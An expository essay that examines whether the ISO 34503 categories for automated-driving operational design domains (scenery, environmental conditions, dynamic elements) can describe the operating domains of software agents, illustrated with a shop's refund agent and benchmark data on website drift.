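# Scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements as categories for the operating domains of software agents

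## How vehicle standards divide an operational design domain

In automated driving, an operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which developers designed a system to work safely. If the ODD of a driverless taxi covers dry city streets by day, buyers, testers and regulators know in advance that the taxi should not drive on a mountain road in snow. The international standard ISO 34503:2023 sorts these conditions into three categories: scenery (roads, junctions and other fixed features), environmental conditions (weather, light and connectivity) and dynamic elements (anything that moves, including the vehicle itself). Language models now also work as agents on websites, in file systems and in databases, and their developers need a way to specify where those agents may work. To judge whether the three categories can serve that purpose, it is first necessary to understand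 what they mean for vehicles.

### What the concept is for

Most current definitions of an operational design domain (ODD) go back to J3016, a taxonomy of driving automation from the engineering society SAE. According to DGITM (2022), the French government's directorate for transport, the 2018 edition of J3016 drew on a definition that the US Department of Transportation attempted in 2016. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a specification for the British standards body BSI, uses much the same wording to define an ODD as the operating conditions for which developers specifically designed a driving automation system or one of its features. These conditions can include limits on weather, place and time of day, or a requirement that some kind of road or traffic be present or absent.

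The operational design domain (ODD) matters most at levels 3 and 4 of SAE's automation scale, so *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) applies mainly to those levels. A level 3 system drives itself but may require a human to take over. A level 4 system needs no human driver as long as it stays inside its ODD. A level 5 system could drive everywhere, so its ODD has no limits to describe.

ISO's stated aim is "informed safety", meaning that users know what a system can and cannot do. A city council can write an ODD into its requirements when it buys a shuttle service. A manufacturer can write one to tell buyers what its vehicle handles, and base its safety case on that ODD. Testers need the ODD because, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out, nobody can list every driving situation, so the test cases have to cover the essential scenarios in the design. ISO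 also wants tests outside the ODD, to make sure that nobody can misuse the system in situations it was never meant for.

Regulators have begun to write operational design domains into law. French traffic rules, as DGITM describes them, define highly automated driving partly by what a vehicle can handle within its design domain without asking the driver to take over during a manoeuvre. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists them as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. A few months before the vote, the law firm Sidley wrote in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the draft would require manufacturers to describe geographic limits, roadway characteristics,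 environmental conditions and key dynamic elements such as other road users. This is close to ISO's division, except that geography is a separate category, though the grouping may be the law firm's own.

### Target and current operational domains

Two terms are easy to confuse with the ODD. The target operational domain is the set of conditions in the place where the system will operate, and it may include conditions outside the ODD. The current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment.

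One example in Khastgir's specification is the Capri project's off-road trial in the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The trial's ODD allowed the vehicle to drive in shared space but not on public roads, and on paved surfaces but not loose ones. It allowed wind up to 15 metres per second and rain up to 10 millimetres per hour, which is just inside the specification's band for heavy rain. The vehicle could meet pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, animals and non-motorised traffic. Suppose the park gets a few downpours of 30 millimetres per hour each year. These belong to the target operational domain but lie outside the ODD. When one begins, the current operational domain is no longer within the ODD, and the vehicle has to react.

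Khastgir lists the possible reactions. The system can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a stable stop. It can switch to a degraded mode, or, at level 3, ask the driver to take back control. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), the draft of the later standard, spells out the mechanism: the system tracks the values of the ODD's attributes in near real time, compares them with the permitted values, and forecasts an approaching boundary early enough to act. (An attribute is one named condition, such as rainfall or road type.)

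All this assumes that an ODD is incomplete, and ISO acknowledges that in practice it always will be. Part of the reason is that, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes, domain experts have traditionally written ODDs by hand early in development, before anyone has seen the system operate.

The 2023 ISO standard is not quite consistent about whether the target operational domain or the ODD is larger. According to one paragraph, the target domain will often be a superset of the ODD. According to a later passage, the ODD of any system operating in a target domain can be expected to be a superset of that domain. Both statements can be true if "target operational domain" has two meanings. If the term describes a real place, the domain nearly always contains something the developers did not foresee, so the vehicle needs fallbacks. The term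 can also mean a list of requirements that a city gives suppliers, in which case only a vehicle whose ODD covers the whole list should be allowed to operate there.

### The three categories in ISO 34503

A top-level category is one of the broadest headings under which a taxonomy sorts its attributes. ISO's three, with the definitions slightly shortened, are these:

| Category | Definition in the 2023 standard | Main attributes |
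|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Non-movable elements of the vehicle's operating environment | Zones, drivable area, junctions, basic road structures, special structures, temporary drivable area structures |
| Environmental conditions | Weather and other atmospheric conditions, connectivity, and other conditions of the environment that do not count as scenery | Weather (air temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall), particulates, illumination, connectivity |
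| Dynamic elements | Movable objects or actors in the ODD within the timeframe of the driving task | Traffic agents, subject vehicle |

A "non-movable" element can still change, so a traffic light and a bridge that opens for ships both count as scenery. The fullest explanation appears only in the 2022 draft, where the top-level classification uses the term "spatially fixed" and an opening bridge is described as changing its state but not its location. The "driving task" covers steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but not scheduling the trip or choosing the destination. A traffic agent is anyone who uses a road or the pavement beside it, and the subject vehicle is the vehicle whose ODD is being described.

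Khastgir's 2020 text gives concrete examples of the attributes. Drivable area is by far the largest entry under scenery. It covers road type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface, which may be cracked, icy or flooded. Zones include school zones and geofenced areas. Special structures include tunnels, rail crossings and toll plazas.

The environmental attributes have units, and some have instructions for measuring them. Wind is given as an average over a stated interval, preferably two to ten minutes, plus a gust value. A rainfall limit must include the time and area over which it holds, because rain can vary within seconds and tens of metres. Daytime means more than 2,000 lux of ambient light, and night means less than 1 lux. Connectivity covers links between vehicles, links to infrastructure, and satellite positioning, and is an ODD attribute only if the vehicle needs it to drive safely.

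Dynamic elements include traffic and the subject vehicle's speed. The traffic entry covers types of road user as well as density, volume and flow rate, which describe traffic as a whole. The human driver or dispatcher is not part of the ODD but has to know its limits.

The writer of an ODD can stop at any level of the hierarchy, but permitting "rainfall" without further detail commits the system to every kind of rainfall. If the vehicle can handle only light rain, under 2.5 millimetres per hour in the draft's example, the writer has to specify that limit. Attributes can also depend on each other. In Khastgir's example, a vehicle may drive at 70 miles per hour when dry and 40 in rain, so its speed, a property of the subject vehicle, depends on an environmental condition.

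The three headings give each attribute a place, so a reader checking whether an ODD is complete knows where to look, but they do not themselves permit or forbid anything. Neither the 2020 text nor the draft ranks one heading above another. People may add their own attributes, but the draft requires them to put each one in the correct group and justify the placement. The same requirement would apply to anyone adding websites or payment systems. The industry association ASAM uses nearly the same headings as ISO in its OpenODD format, according to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025).

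### From PAS 1883 to the ISO standard

The split reached ISO through a British specification, PAS 1883:2020. A publicly available specification (PAS) is a fast-track document that does not rank as a British Standard. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick was the technical author, and a British government centre for automated vehicles sponsored the work. BSI's catalogue lists the specification as published on 31 August 2020 and withdrawn on 25 March 2025.

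The content of PAS 1883 had informed ISO 34503:2023, so when BSI withdrew PAS 1883, it removed what the international standard had superseded and reissued the rest as guidance on applying that standard (BSI, 2025). *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (BSI, 2025) adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users. According to the scope BSI set out in *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the guide also includes detailed examples of how to describe wind and rainfall over space and time. The reseller en-standard.eu dates the guide's release to 13 March 2025, twelve days before the old text was withdrawn.

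The 2020 categories have nearly the same names as ISO's, but their contents differ slightly, most of all under environmental conditions. Khastgir defined these as only weather and other atmospheric conditions, but listed connectivity among them, even though a mobile phone signal is not an atmospheric condition. ISO fixed this inconsistency in two steps. The 2022 draft added connectivity to the definition in brackets. The 2023 standard kept that addition and also included any other environmental condition that is not scenery.

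The treatment of temperature changed in a similar way. In 2020 it appeared only in a note, which listed it with humidity, hail and solar flares as something that people "may" take into account. The draft gave outside air temperature its own heading alongside weather, and the final standard moved it under weather. The scenery headings changed less. Khastgir's "fixed road structures", which included buildings, street lights and vegetation, became "basic road structures", and his "temporary road structures" became temporary structures of the drivable area. He had included refuse collection among the temporary structures, which is odd for scenery because a refuse lorry leaves when it has finished.

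The 2020 text is more explicit about dynamic elements than ISO's later definition. Traffic "shall include parked/stationary vehicles" and also includes animals. A car parked all day therefore counts as dynamic because it could drive away.

The British standard, PAS 1883, excluded the format of an ODD definition from its scope and had no terms for target and current operational domains. The 2023 ISO standard defines both terms and has a clause on how to write an ODD definition, with rules for inclusions, exclusions and conditional statements.

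### Where the words come from

The terms "scenery" and "dynamic elements" are older than either standard and were originally used to describe test cases rather than operating domains. In *Concept and development of a unified ontology* (2014), Geyer, Baltzer and colleagues borrowed a common vocabulary for test cases from the theatre. They defined a scene as a scenery, dynamic elements and optional driving instructions. A scene could last several seconds, such as the time one car takes to overtake another.

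A year later, in *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving*, Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues objected that such a scene has no exact end. They redefined a scene as a snapshot containing the scenery, the dynamic elements, the self-representations of all actors and observers, and the relationships among these. Dynamic elements are those that move or are able to move, and Khastgir applies the same idea to parked cars. Scenery is everything stationary in geographical space. Ulbrich and colleagues read Geyer and colleagues as treating a traffic light's position as scenery and its colour as a dynamic element. They placed both in the scenery, as ISO does. Khastgir and the ISO draft both credit their paper for the definition of dynamic elements, which they modified.

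The standards treat environmental conditions as a separate category, whereas Ulbrich and colleagues include weather and light in the scenery because both are practically stationary in a snapshot only milliseconds old. An operational design domain has to hold for whole trips. Rain can start and stop during an hour's drive while the road stays the same, and Khastgir notes that such conditions vary strongly over time and distance. This longer time span is probably why the standards list weather separately. If so, what counts as fixed depends on the time span considered, and anyone who applies the categories outside driving has to specify one first.

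Neither standard has a heading for self-representations, which for Ulbrich and colleagues held an actor's skills and abilities, such as a sensor's field of view, together with its position, motion and internal signals. The closest entry is the subject vehicle, which falls under dynamic elements along with traffic. In Khastgir's text, that entry covers speed and, optionally, predefined routes and the manoeuvres that the vehicle can perform, such as changing lanes. ISO deals with the vehicle's internal condition only in an informative annex, which imposes no requirements. The taxonomy thus kept only the outward half of the self-representation, which was tolerable for cars.

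### Agents, harnesses and the refund example

A software agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out with tools. ISO's "traffic agents" are road users, which is an unrelated meaning. The harness is the software around the model that supplies context, runs tool calls, keeps memory and enforces permissions. A resource is anything an agent reads or changes at an address, such as a page, file, database, code repository or programming interface. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) treats every tool call as either a read, which queries an underlying database, or a write, which changes the database's state. This description fits files and orders better than it fits people. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) says that a test environment for agents should have tools, entities that behave realistically, and a setting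 with organisational relationships and rules.

The example used throughout is an online shop's refund agent. An assignment might begin when a customer emails to say that a parcel never arrived. The agent looks up the order in a database, reads the tracking page on the courier's website, and works out whether the shop owes the money. It then pays the refund through a payment interface or hands the case on. It can also pass work to a second agent. Refunds are limited to £100, so if the model tries to pay £140, the harness blocks the call.

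The distinction between the three operational domains applies fairly easily to this agent. If the shop designed and tested it for English messages about single parcels, those messages are part of its ODD. The shop's real inbox will also receive complaints in Polish, letters from lawyers and occasional forged receipts, which belong to the target operational domain. If the courier's website is down this morning, the outage is part of the current operational domain.

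The ODD concept has already been extended beyond road vehicles, but it is less certain that the three categories can be. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, cites a 2025 German specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, that defines an ODD for AI systems rather than vehicles. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) goes further and proposes an ODD taxonomy for general AI systems, including models that handle several kinds of input, but it uses its own categories, such as the application domain and the users or human agents in a system's life cycle. No published work appears to apply scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements to software agents one by one, so the counterparts in the following sections are proposals unless a source is named. As a first outline, the orders database and the courier's website correspond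 to scenery, and slow responses and heavy load correspond to weather. The customers and the second agent are dynamic elements, and the refund agent itself corresponds to ISO's subject vehicle.

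## Scenery and the fixed resources of a software agent

ISO counts a traffic light or an opening bridge as scenery because it stays in place while its state changes. ISO's 2022 draft applies the same rule to a road whose traffic changes direction with the time of day. A note in ISO (2023) limits the definition to operational design domains (ODDs), and FAME's *Scenery element* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, repeats the definition and its notes as the current consensus.

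Software has no comparable locations. The courier could move its website to another data centre overnight and the refund agent would work as before. Something else has to take the place of location, and three candidates are a lasting address, a lasting structure, and slow change relative to the length of the task. These criteria often lead to the same classification, but not always.

### A lasting address

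Under the address test, a resource is scenery if the agent can keep finding it at the same web address, file path or database name. The courier's tracking page passes because its address stays the same while the parcel's status changes from "in transit" to "delivered", much as a traffic light stays in place while it changes from red to green. The orders database passes too, although staff and customers add rows all day. The test excludes anything that exists only briefly, such as a one-time payment link or a temporary file that the harness deletes at the end of the task.

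It is right to ignore changes of content when deciding what counts as scenery, because agents normally work with live content. If scenery had to be static, almost nothing an agent works with would count. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) contains tasks built on 121 live servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Of these tasks, 88% read live data and 12% changed something on the server.

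Unlike a road, which is the same for every car, a web address can lead to different things for different visitors. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, lists ordinary variations that can break an agent's method of finding a button: A/B tests, which show different visitors different versions of a site, translation, layouts that adapt to the screen, and pop-ups. Some sites also block certain visitors entirely. *Back to Basics* (2026) tested agents on live websites and had to leave out nine sites because they blocked the researchers' network.

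The courier may also move its tracking page to a new address and redirect visitors from the old one. Under a strict address test, one piece of scenery has disappeared and another has appeared, even though the agent still reads the same page.

The address test also wrongly counts people and other agents as scenery. A customer has an email address and the second agent has a network address, and both addresses may last for years. But a customer can start to act at any time, like the parked car in the British specification. The test therefore has to be limited to resources, and people and other agents should be classed as dynamic elements.

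### A lasting structure

Under the structure test, a resource is scenery if its structure stays the same while its content changes. The structure of a database is its schema, which lists the tables, their columns and the type of data in each column. The structure of a file system is its directory tree. The structure of a website is the layout of its pages, the controls on them and the order of the steps.

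The courier's website may fail this test even though it passes the address test. If the courier adds a log-in page before the tracking page in a redesign, the old sequence of steps will no longer work, even though the address is the same. The orders database passes, but it would fail if one of the shop's own developers renamed a column.

Resources differ in who controls their changes as much as in how often they change. El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026), in *SKILL.nb*, point out that a user can often keep a desktop application at one version, and that programming interfaces typically come with explicit contracts and announcements of breaking changes. A website can change without either. For the refund agent, the orders schema stays fixed for as long as the shop wants, the payment interface probably stays fixed until a change is announced, and the courier's website usually stays the same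 but could change without notice.

"Structure" also has layers. *MAGNET* (2026), a study of mobile apps, distinguishes appearance drift from workflow drift, in which developers reorganise the steps of a task such as changing the currency to US dollars. The meaning of a control and the user's goal tend to stay the same through both. An ODD writer has to choose which layer must stay fixed. A new colour for the "Track parcel" button should not matter to an agent that reads the page's code, but a new log-in step would matter to any agent.

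Under ISO's rule, scenery may change state, but a redesign is not that kind of change. A traffic light has a few states and a bridge is either open or closed, so the developers of a vehicle know all the states in advance. A redesign produces a state that nobody has described, so an agent's developers could not have tested it. The structure therefore includes the list of possible parcel statuses, but not the status of any one parcel.

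### Slow change relative to the task

Nothing online is fixed for ever, so it is natural to ask whether a resource will stay the same for long enough. Suppose that a page changes at random, once in 30 days on average, and that a change is equally likely at every moment. The chance that it changes at least once during a task of duration T is then

P = 1 − exp(−T / 30 days)

For n pages that change independently, T is multiplied by n.

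The formula requires the duration of a task. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova et al., 2026) tested agents on 152 tasks on mock sites for shopping, rail tickets, hotels and documents. With the model Gemini 3.8 Flash in the OpenManus harness, tasks took 221 seconds on average, with a median of 131 seconds. A single refund is a task of about this length. The 16-hour row in the table below assumes that the shop gives the agent a backlog as one assignment at 5 p.m. and collects the results at 9 a.m.

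| Task duration | Chance that one page changes | Chance that at least one of 50 independent pages changes |
|---|---|---|
| 131 seconds | 0.005% | 0.25% |
| 221 seconds | 0.009% | 0.4% |
| 5 minutes | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 16 hours | 2.2% | 67% |
| 1 week | 21% | over 99.99% |

Nearly every page is effectively fixed during a single refund. But if the overnight backlog involves 50 independent pages, at least one will change on two nights out of three. The same page can therefore be scenery for one assignment and not for another. The ISO standard similarly ties its dynamic elements to the timeframe of the task.

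The overnight figure of 67% depends heavily on the assumption that pages change independently. If the 50 pages belong to five websites and each site changes all its pages at once, there are only five independent sources of change, and the figure drops to about 11%. Changes are also not random in time. A courier's developers may release updates on weekday mornings and avoid the weeks before Christmas, so an agent could lower its risk by working at night.

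The rate also depends on what counts as a change. A rail site's booking form may keep its layout for a year while the number of free seats changes every minute. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) points out that most agents base an action on what they observed before or at the start of a reasoning step, so an action that was right for the observed screen may be out of date when the agent carries it out. The runs by Emelyanov and colleagues took 221 seconds for an average of 7.8 steps, or 28 seconds per step. Content that changes once a minute on average would change during 38% of such steps. The form is scenery, but an ODD cannot treat its seat count as fixed even for half a minute.

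None of the three tests is sufficient alone, but they can be combined. The address identifies the resource, the ODD describes its structure, and the rate of change determines how long that description can be trusted. A resource would count as scenery if it has a lasting address and its structure is unlikely to change during the longest assignment that the ODD permits. The writer has to set a numerical limit for "unlikely". At a limit of 1%, a page whose structure changes once in 30 days is scenery for assignments of up to about seven hours. If the same limit applies to 50 such pages together, and they change independently, the maximum is under nine minutes. The shop can avoid the calculation for its own database by freezing the schema while the agent works.

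### How often live sites change enough to break a task

The 30-day figure is only an illustration. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare agents, provide better evidence because tasks on live websites expire and someone has to remove them.

Two studies have checked how many tasks in Mind2Web, a 2023 dataset of web tasks, are out of date. *WebCanvas* (2024) reviewed 780 of the tasks on the live web and found that 96 (12%) no longer applied because content or procedures had changed. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) took a random sample of 650 and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated reference path, the recorded sequence of steps that solves the task. The two figures are not directly comparable because the 47% includes tasks with outdated paths. An outdated path would stop a fixed script, but a capable agent might still complete the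 task by another route.

At the higher figure, if about two years had passed and tasks broke at a constant rate, the average task would last about three years. Any one task would then have about a 0.06% chance of breaking during a 16-hour assignment. The chance that at least one of 50 independent tasks would break is about 3%, far below the 67% in the table. The estimate is crude, since some tasks were invalid only because a date in them had passed. Still, it suggests that most page changes do not affect a given task, so an ODD writer who counts every edit will be much too cautious.

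Xue and colleagues used their findings to build Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites, and promised to replace tasks that expire. By October 2026, *Back to Basics* used only 280 of them, leaving out outdated tasks and those that no agent could complete from the study's network. It also cut WebVoyager, an older benchmark on 15 sites, from 643 tasks to 536. The 107 removed tasks included 48 that were impossible and 16 with outdated text. Removing them raised one agent configuration's score by nearly nine points, from 60.3% to 69.2%. The automatic judge had marked the agent's work as successful on 17 of the removed tasks, so either some of those tasks were still feasible or the judge passed work that should have failed.

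Such counts are imprecise because evaluators apply different standards. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), the developers of Browser Use, a web agent, excluded 55 WebVoyager tasks as "impossible", although many were only difficult. Another company, Skyvern, rewrote many tasks, which made them easier.

Not every expired task is evidence of changed scenery, either. *WebFovea* (2026) examined 100 public tasks on live sites. In 13, the reference answer no longer matched the site, because the data had been updated or the answer used another definition of the quantity. Another 16 used sites that the researchers' network could not reach. Where only the data had changed, the page had new content in the same structure, as expected of scenery, and the answer key was at fault. The unreachable sites were a problem of connectivity or access, not structure.

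Drift also affects agents that work in a command line. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks can depend on software packages, programming interfaces and websites, and found issues in roughly a third of the benchmark. The causes were drift, faulty environments and instructions that did not match the tests, so drift alone must account for less than a third of the benchmark.

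A shop could borrow the maintenance procedure of *PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark for personalised web agents. The procedure first replays recorded paths on the live site, which takes little compute because no model is involved. If at least three replays reach their recorded final pages, the task stays in the benchmark. Otherwise, a strong model receives the correct target and tries to reach it, which helps show whether only the interface has changed or the task has become impossible. If the shop replayed a few recorded lookups on the courier's site every morning, it would know before the first customer wrote in whether its ODD still described the site correctly.

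### What a redesign does to an agent

How much structure has to stay the same depends on the agent. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) uses three mock websites (an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop), each with six interfaces modelled on different eras of web design. Some older versions had the search box at the bottom of the page or lacked a table of contents, and a modern one added pop-up adverts. The 231 goals and the underlying data stayed the same, so any difference in success came from the interface. The interface made no difference for people, whose baseline was 97.1% on all six versions.

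The effect of the page changes on the models depended on their input. Qwen-3 VL 8B's success rate ranged from 20.4% to 27.8% across versions of the page when it read the HTML code, and from 2.6% to 21.4% when it worked from screenshots with numbered labels on the controls. The visible page had changed more than the code beneath it. An operational design domain (ODD) for an agent that works from screenshots therefore needs tighter limits on layout than one for an agent that reads code.

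Training on one version of the interface lowered performance on a later one. Ishmam and Marino trained the text model Qwen-3 4B on only the oldest interface. It then solved 23.0% of tasks on that interface but 9.7% on the fifth, where the untrained model solved 18.8%. After training on the first five versions, it solved 29.7% on the sixth, which was not used in training, compared with 23.0% without training. These were open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and much stronger ones are now available, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to current products. The pattern is more useful because it shows that an agent fitted closely to one structure has a narrower ODD than its developers may realise, and that varied training can widen it.

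As an alternative to varied training, El Hattami and colleagues stored workflows as notebooks in which each step can have executable code, a plain-language description, and checks before and after it. If a check fails because the site has changed, the agent ignores the code and follows the description. The system learned workflows on version 15.7 of GitLab, a website for managing code, and then used them unchanged on two later versions. Compared with learning afresh on the new version, the success rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on version 16.11 and 0.6 points higher on version 18.9. Other methods that reuse past experience lost between 10.6 and 14.4 points. An ODD could reasonably list "GitLab 15.7 to 18.9" for the notebook system, but should list only a single version for the others.

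Developers can also test directly how structure affects an agent. Emelyanov and colleagues vary the controls on a page while keeping the task and the success conditions the same, and 82 of their 87 variants change exactly one control. In one pair of tasks, the agent has to enter a departure date of 4 October 2026, either by picking it from a pop-up calendar or by typing it into a date field. The proposed measure is success on the original tasks minus success on their variants. The published results do not yet separate the two, so they don't show which controls cause trouble. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole applications, giving agents the same tasks on different releases of the same program after checking that each task is feasible on all of them.

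### Counterparts of ISO's scenery attributes

Each of ISO's scenery attributes may have a counterpart in software. A comparison is useful only if a tester could write down permitted values for the counterpart and check them, as vehicle engineers do. In one example from Khastgir, the vehicle needs at least two lanes, each at least 3.7 metres wide. Zones are left out here because their counterparts are mostly permissions, which are covered later.

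| Scenery attribute | Proposed counterpart | What a tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| Drivable area type | Kind of interface: browser, shell, database, programming interface | Whether the kind is on the permitted list |
| Drivable area geometry | Page layout, schema, directory tree | Version, form of each control, depth of the tree |
| Lane specification | Local conventions | Language, date format, currency; nothing for lane width |
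| Signs | Documentation and tool descriptions | Whether they exist and match what the tool does |
| Drivable area edge | Limit of the area open to the agent | Resemblance only; the limit is a permission |
| Drivable area surface | Format and quality of the content | Text or image, share of missing values |
| Junctions | Links, redirects, transfers between services | Number and kind of crossings |
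| Special structures | Log-ins, payment steps, checks for robots | Presence and type |
| Basic road structures | Adverts, cookie notices and menus around the content | Whether they cover a control |
| Temporary structures | Maintenance windows, data migrations | Announced start and end |

#### Types of resource

Drivable area type is the easiest to apply to software agents. Khastgir's list runs from motorways to shared space, and *OS Agents* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) similarly sorts the environments of agents that operate computers into desktop, mobile and web. These three categories are too coarse for the refund agent, which uses a database, a website, a payment interface and an inbox, but there is no agreed finer list.

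The nearest thing to a scenery taxonomy for software agents is a classification of their tools. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published by the US standards agency in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts, noted that nobody had attempted a comprehensive taxonomy of agent tools. The participants proposed seven ways to classify them: by function, access, risk, reliability, the form in which the agent uses the tool, how easily people can monitor it, and how much freedom the agent has in using it. They did not settle on one, and some suggested combining several.

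NIST worked out two of these approaches. The classification by function has three groups: perception (tools such as internal databases and internet search), reasoning (planning aids, calculators and memory) and action (log-ins, website interaction, running code, calendars, robots, phone calls and contact with other agents). It does not work well as a list of resource types because it groups tools by what the agent does with them, whereas ISO's scenery lists what is present in the environment. The orders database counts as perception when the agent looks up a parcel, but a script that changes the order's status would count as action, so one resource appears in two groups. The action group also includes phone calls and contact with other agents, which involve what ISO would call dynamic elements.

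NIST's classification by access is more helpful. It combines three levels of permission (read only, constrained write and write) with two kinds of environment, trusted and untrusted. An agent that searches the open internet for a report has read-only access in an untrusted environment. A coding agent in a trusted repository has full write access. The refund agent reads the courier's site, which is untrusted, and makes constrained writes to the payment interface, where the limit is £100. Permission depends on what the shop allows the agent to do, so it is not a property of the scenery. Trust is closer to a scenery property, because a tester can ask who is able to write to a resource. ISO has no scenery attribute for trust, since vehicle makers seldom need to know who built a road. Trust can also vary within one resource. The shop's database is trusted, but its "delivery notes" column contains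 whatever customers typed. Pages and fields that contain instructions fit more than one category, and a later section deals with them.

#### Structure, conventions and surface

Geometry carries over well because structure has measurable properties. A vehicle's ODD limits the gradient or the radius of a curve, and an agent's ODD could similarly permit "schema version 12" or "pop-up and typed date fields". It could also limit directory depth, though there is little evidence on which depths cause trouble.

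Lanes have only a partial counterpart in software. Lane width has no plausible equivalent, and comparing the number of lanes to the number of simultaneous connections is only a metaphor. Direction of travel is more like the order of day and month in a date, because both are local conventions that a driver or an agent has to know. The date 04/10/2026 means 4 October on a British site and 10 April on an American one, so a refund agent that mixes them up may decide that a parcel is six months late. An ODD can list the permitted formats, and a tester can try the others.

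Khastgir divides surfaces by type, such as loose gravel or uniform asphalt, and by damage, such as potholes. For a software agent, the equivalent of surface type is the form in which a resource presents its content. Most web pages contain text and controls that software can read directly, but some draw everything as a picture. *WebFovea* lists these picture-only interfaces and image puzzles among the structural obstacles that accounted for about six of its 100 tasks. The equivalent of damage is poor data, such as orders without a tracking number. A shop can measure the percentage of these orders, and if it is 3%, the agent needs a plan for them.

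The specification also lists ice and standing water under "surface", although the weather causes them. Software has similar cases, such as a page that loads without its images because the network is slow.

#### Signs

Khastgir distinguishes information, regulatory and warning signs. For a software agent, documentation and tool descriptions that explain how to use a resource are information signs, terms of use are regulatory signs, and a notice that an interface will close in March is a warning sign. The specification also separates signs that can change from those that cannot, and permanent signs from temporary ones. Both distinctions apply directly to agents, since the operator of a tool server can rewrite a description at any time.

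Software signs, such as tool descriptions, are much less reliable than road signs, which are usually accurate. Kamiński and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 97% of tool descriptions on Model Context Protocol servers had at least one recognisable flaw. An ODD should therefore require that someone has compared the description with what the tool does, because requiring only that documentation be present would achieve little.

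#### Junctions and special structures

Links and redirects take an agent from one resource to another, as a junction connects two roads. What matters most is whether the next resource belongs to someone else. Of the tasks that Kamiński and colleagues collected, 29% involved more than one server. Across 24 models, the success rate was about 14% on tasks that required choosing between servers and combining them, compared with about 40% on tasks where the only difficulty was picking the right one of several similar tools. Crossing between servers may not be the only cause, because success also fell with the number of steps, from 39% for chains of one or two tools to 13% for chains of five or more. Even so, a developer could write, test and enforce a limit such as "at most two services per assignment".

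Log-ins fit better among the special structures, which include automatic access control and toll plazas, than among the junctions. A log-in controls access, and a payment step collects money. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from software, belong here too. NIST groups log-ins, CAPTCHAs and digital wallets under authentication, which supports keeping them together. They are easy to specify, because a given kind of log-in is either within the agent's ODD or it is not. However, some appear only under certain conditions, which can include the agent's own earlier requests, whereas a toll plaza is there no matter how often a car has driven past. *Back to Basics* had its agents wait two minutes between visits to the same site because checks for robots became more frequent as requests from one address increased.

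#### Roadside and temporary structures

Basic road structures such as buildings can block a vehicle's view, even though it does not drive on them. Adverts and cookie notices have much the same effect on a web page, and a pop-up advert in Ishmam and Marino's shop interfered with an agent's steps. A useful attribute would be whether the agent can still do its job when something covers the button it needs, which is more informative than the number of adverts but harder to measure.

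Maintenance windows closely resemble roadworks. A courier might announce that tracking will be offline on Sunday from 2 a.m. to 4 a.m. The shop then knows which resource is affected and when, so it can exclude that period from the ODD or give the agent an alternative, such as telling customers that it will check again after 4 a.m. The shop can treat a data migration or an A/B test of a new page design the same way if its owner announces it. However, couriers rarely announce A/B tests and cannot announce crashes in advance. The shop cannot specify in the ODD when the next crash will happen, but it can limit how long the agent waits when the site is down.

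## Environmental conditions and the latency, load and faults an agent meets

A limit on how long the refund agent waits for a crashed website concerns how the website is working at the moment, not how its owner built it. For vehicles, ISO classes temporary conditions such as rain and darkness as environmental conditions. Software agents don't encounter weather, so how useful the category is for them depends on what else its definition covers. ISO changed that definition between the draft and the final standard.

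### The residual clause

The 2023 standard's residual clause covers any other condition of the environment that is not scenery. The draft (ISO, 2022) had no such clause, only a note, which ISO later dropped, that environmental conditions do not contain scenery elements. The final standard therefore uses the distinction from scenery to include further conditions in the category, where the draft had used it to exclude scenery elements.

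The wider definition makes the taxonomy more complete. It covers artificial illumination, such as light from street lamps, which Khastgir had already listed among the environmental conditions in 2020 although it is neither weather nor an atmospheric condition. It also gives ODD writers a place for conditions that nobody foresaw, but it adds no new headings.

The drawback of this definition is that it gives no positive test for an environmental condition. A writer can identify scenery by asking whether something can move, but can often identify an environmental condition only by checking that it is not scenery. The definition doesn't clearly exclude even dynamic elements. Heavy traffic is a condition of the environment and is not scenery, so it seems to qualify, although Khastgir lists traffic density under dynamic elements.

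Vehicle engineers can accept this because most of the category is weather, which everyone recognises. For a software agent, only connectivity and the residual clause remain. Read literally, the clause would then cover the shop's refund policy, the exchange rate of the pound and a public holiday in Poland, which have nothing in common that would help a tester.

### A shared cause as the criterion

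One possible positive criterion is that a condition is ambient if one cause affects many resources at once. This criterion comes from neither standard, but it fits most of the vehicle category well. One rain front wets every road in a district, and nightfall darkens all of them, whereas a pothole affects one spot. Connectivity also fits, since a vehicle that loses its mobile signal loses several services together.

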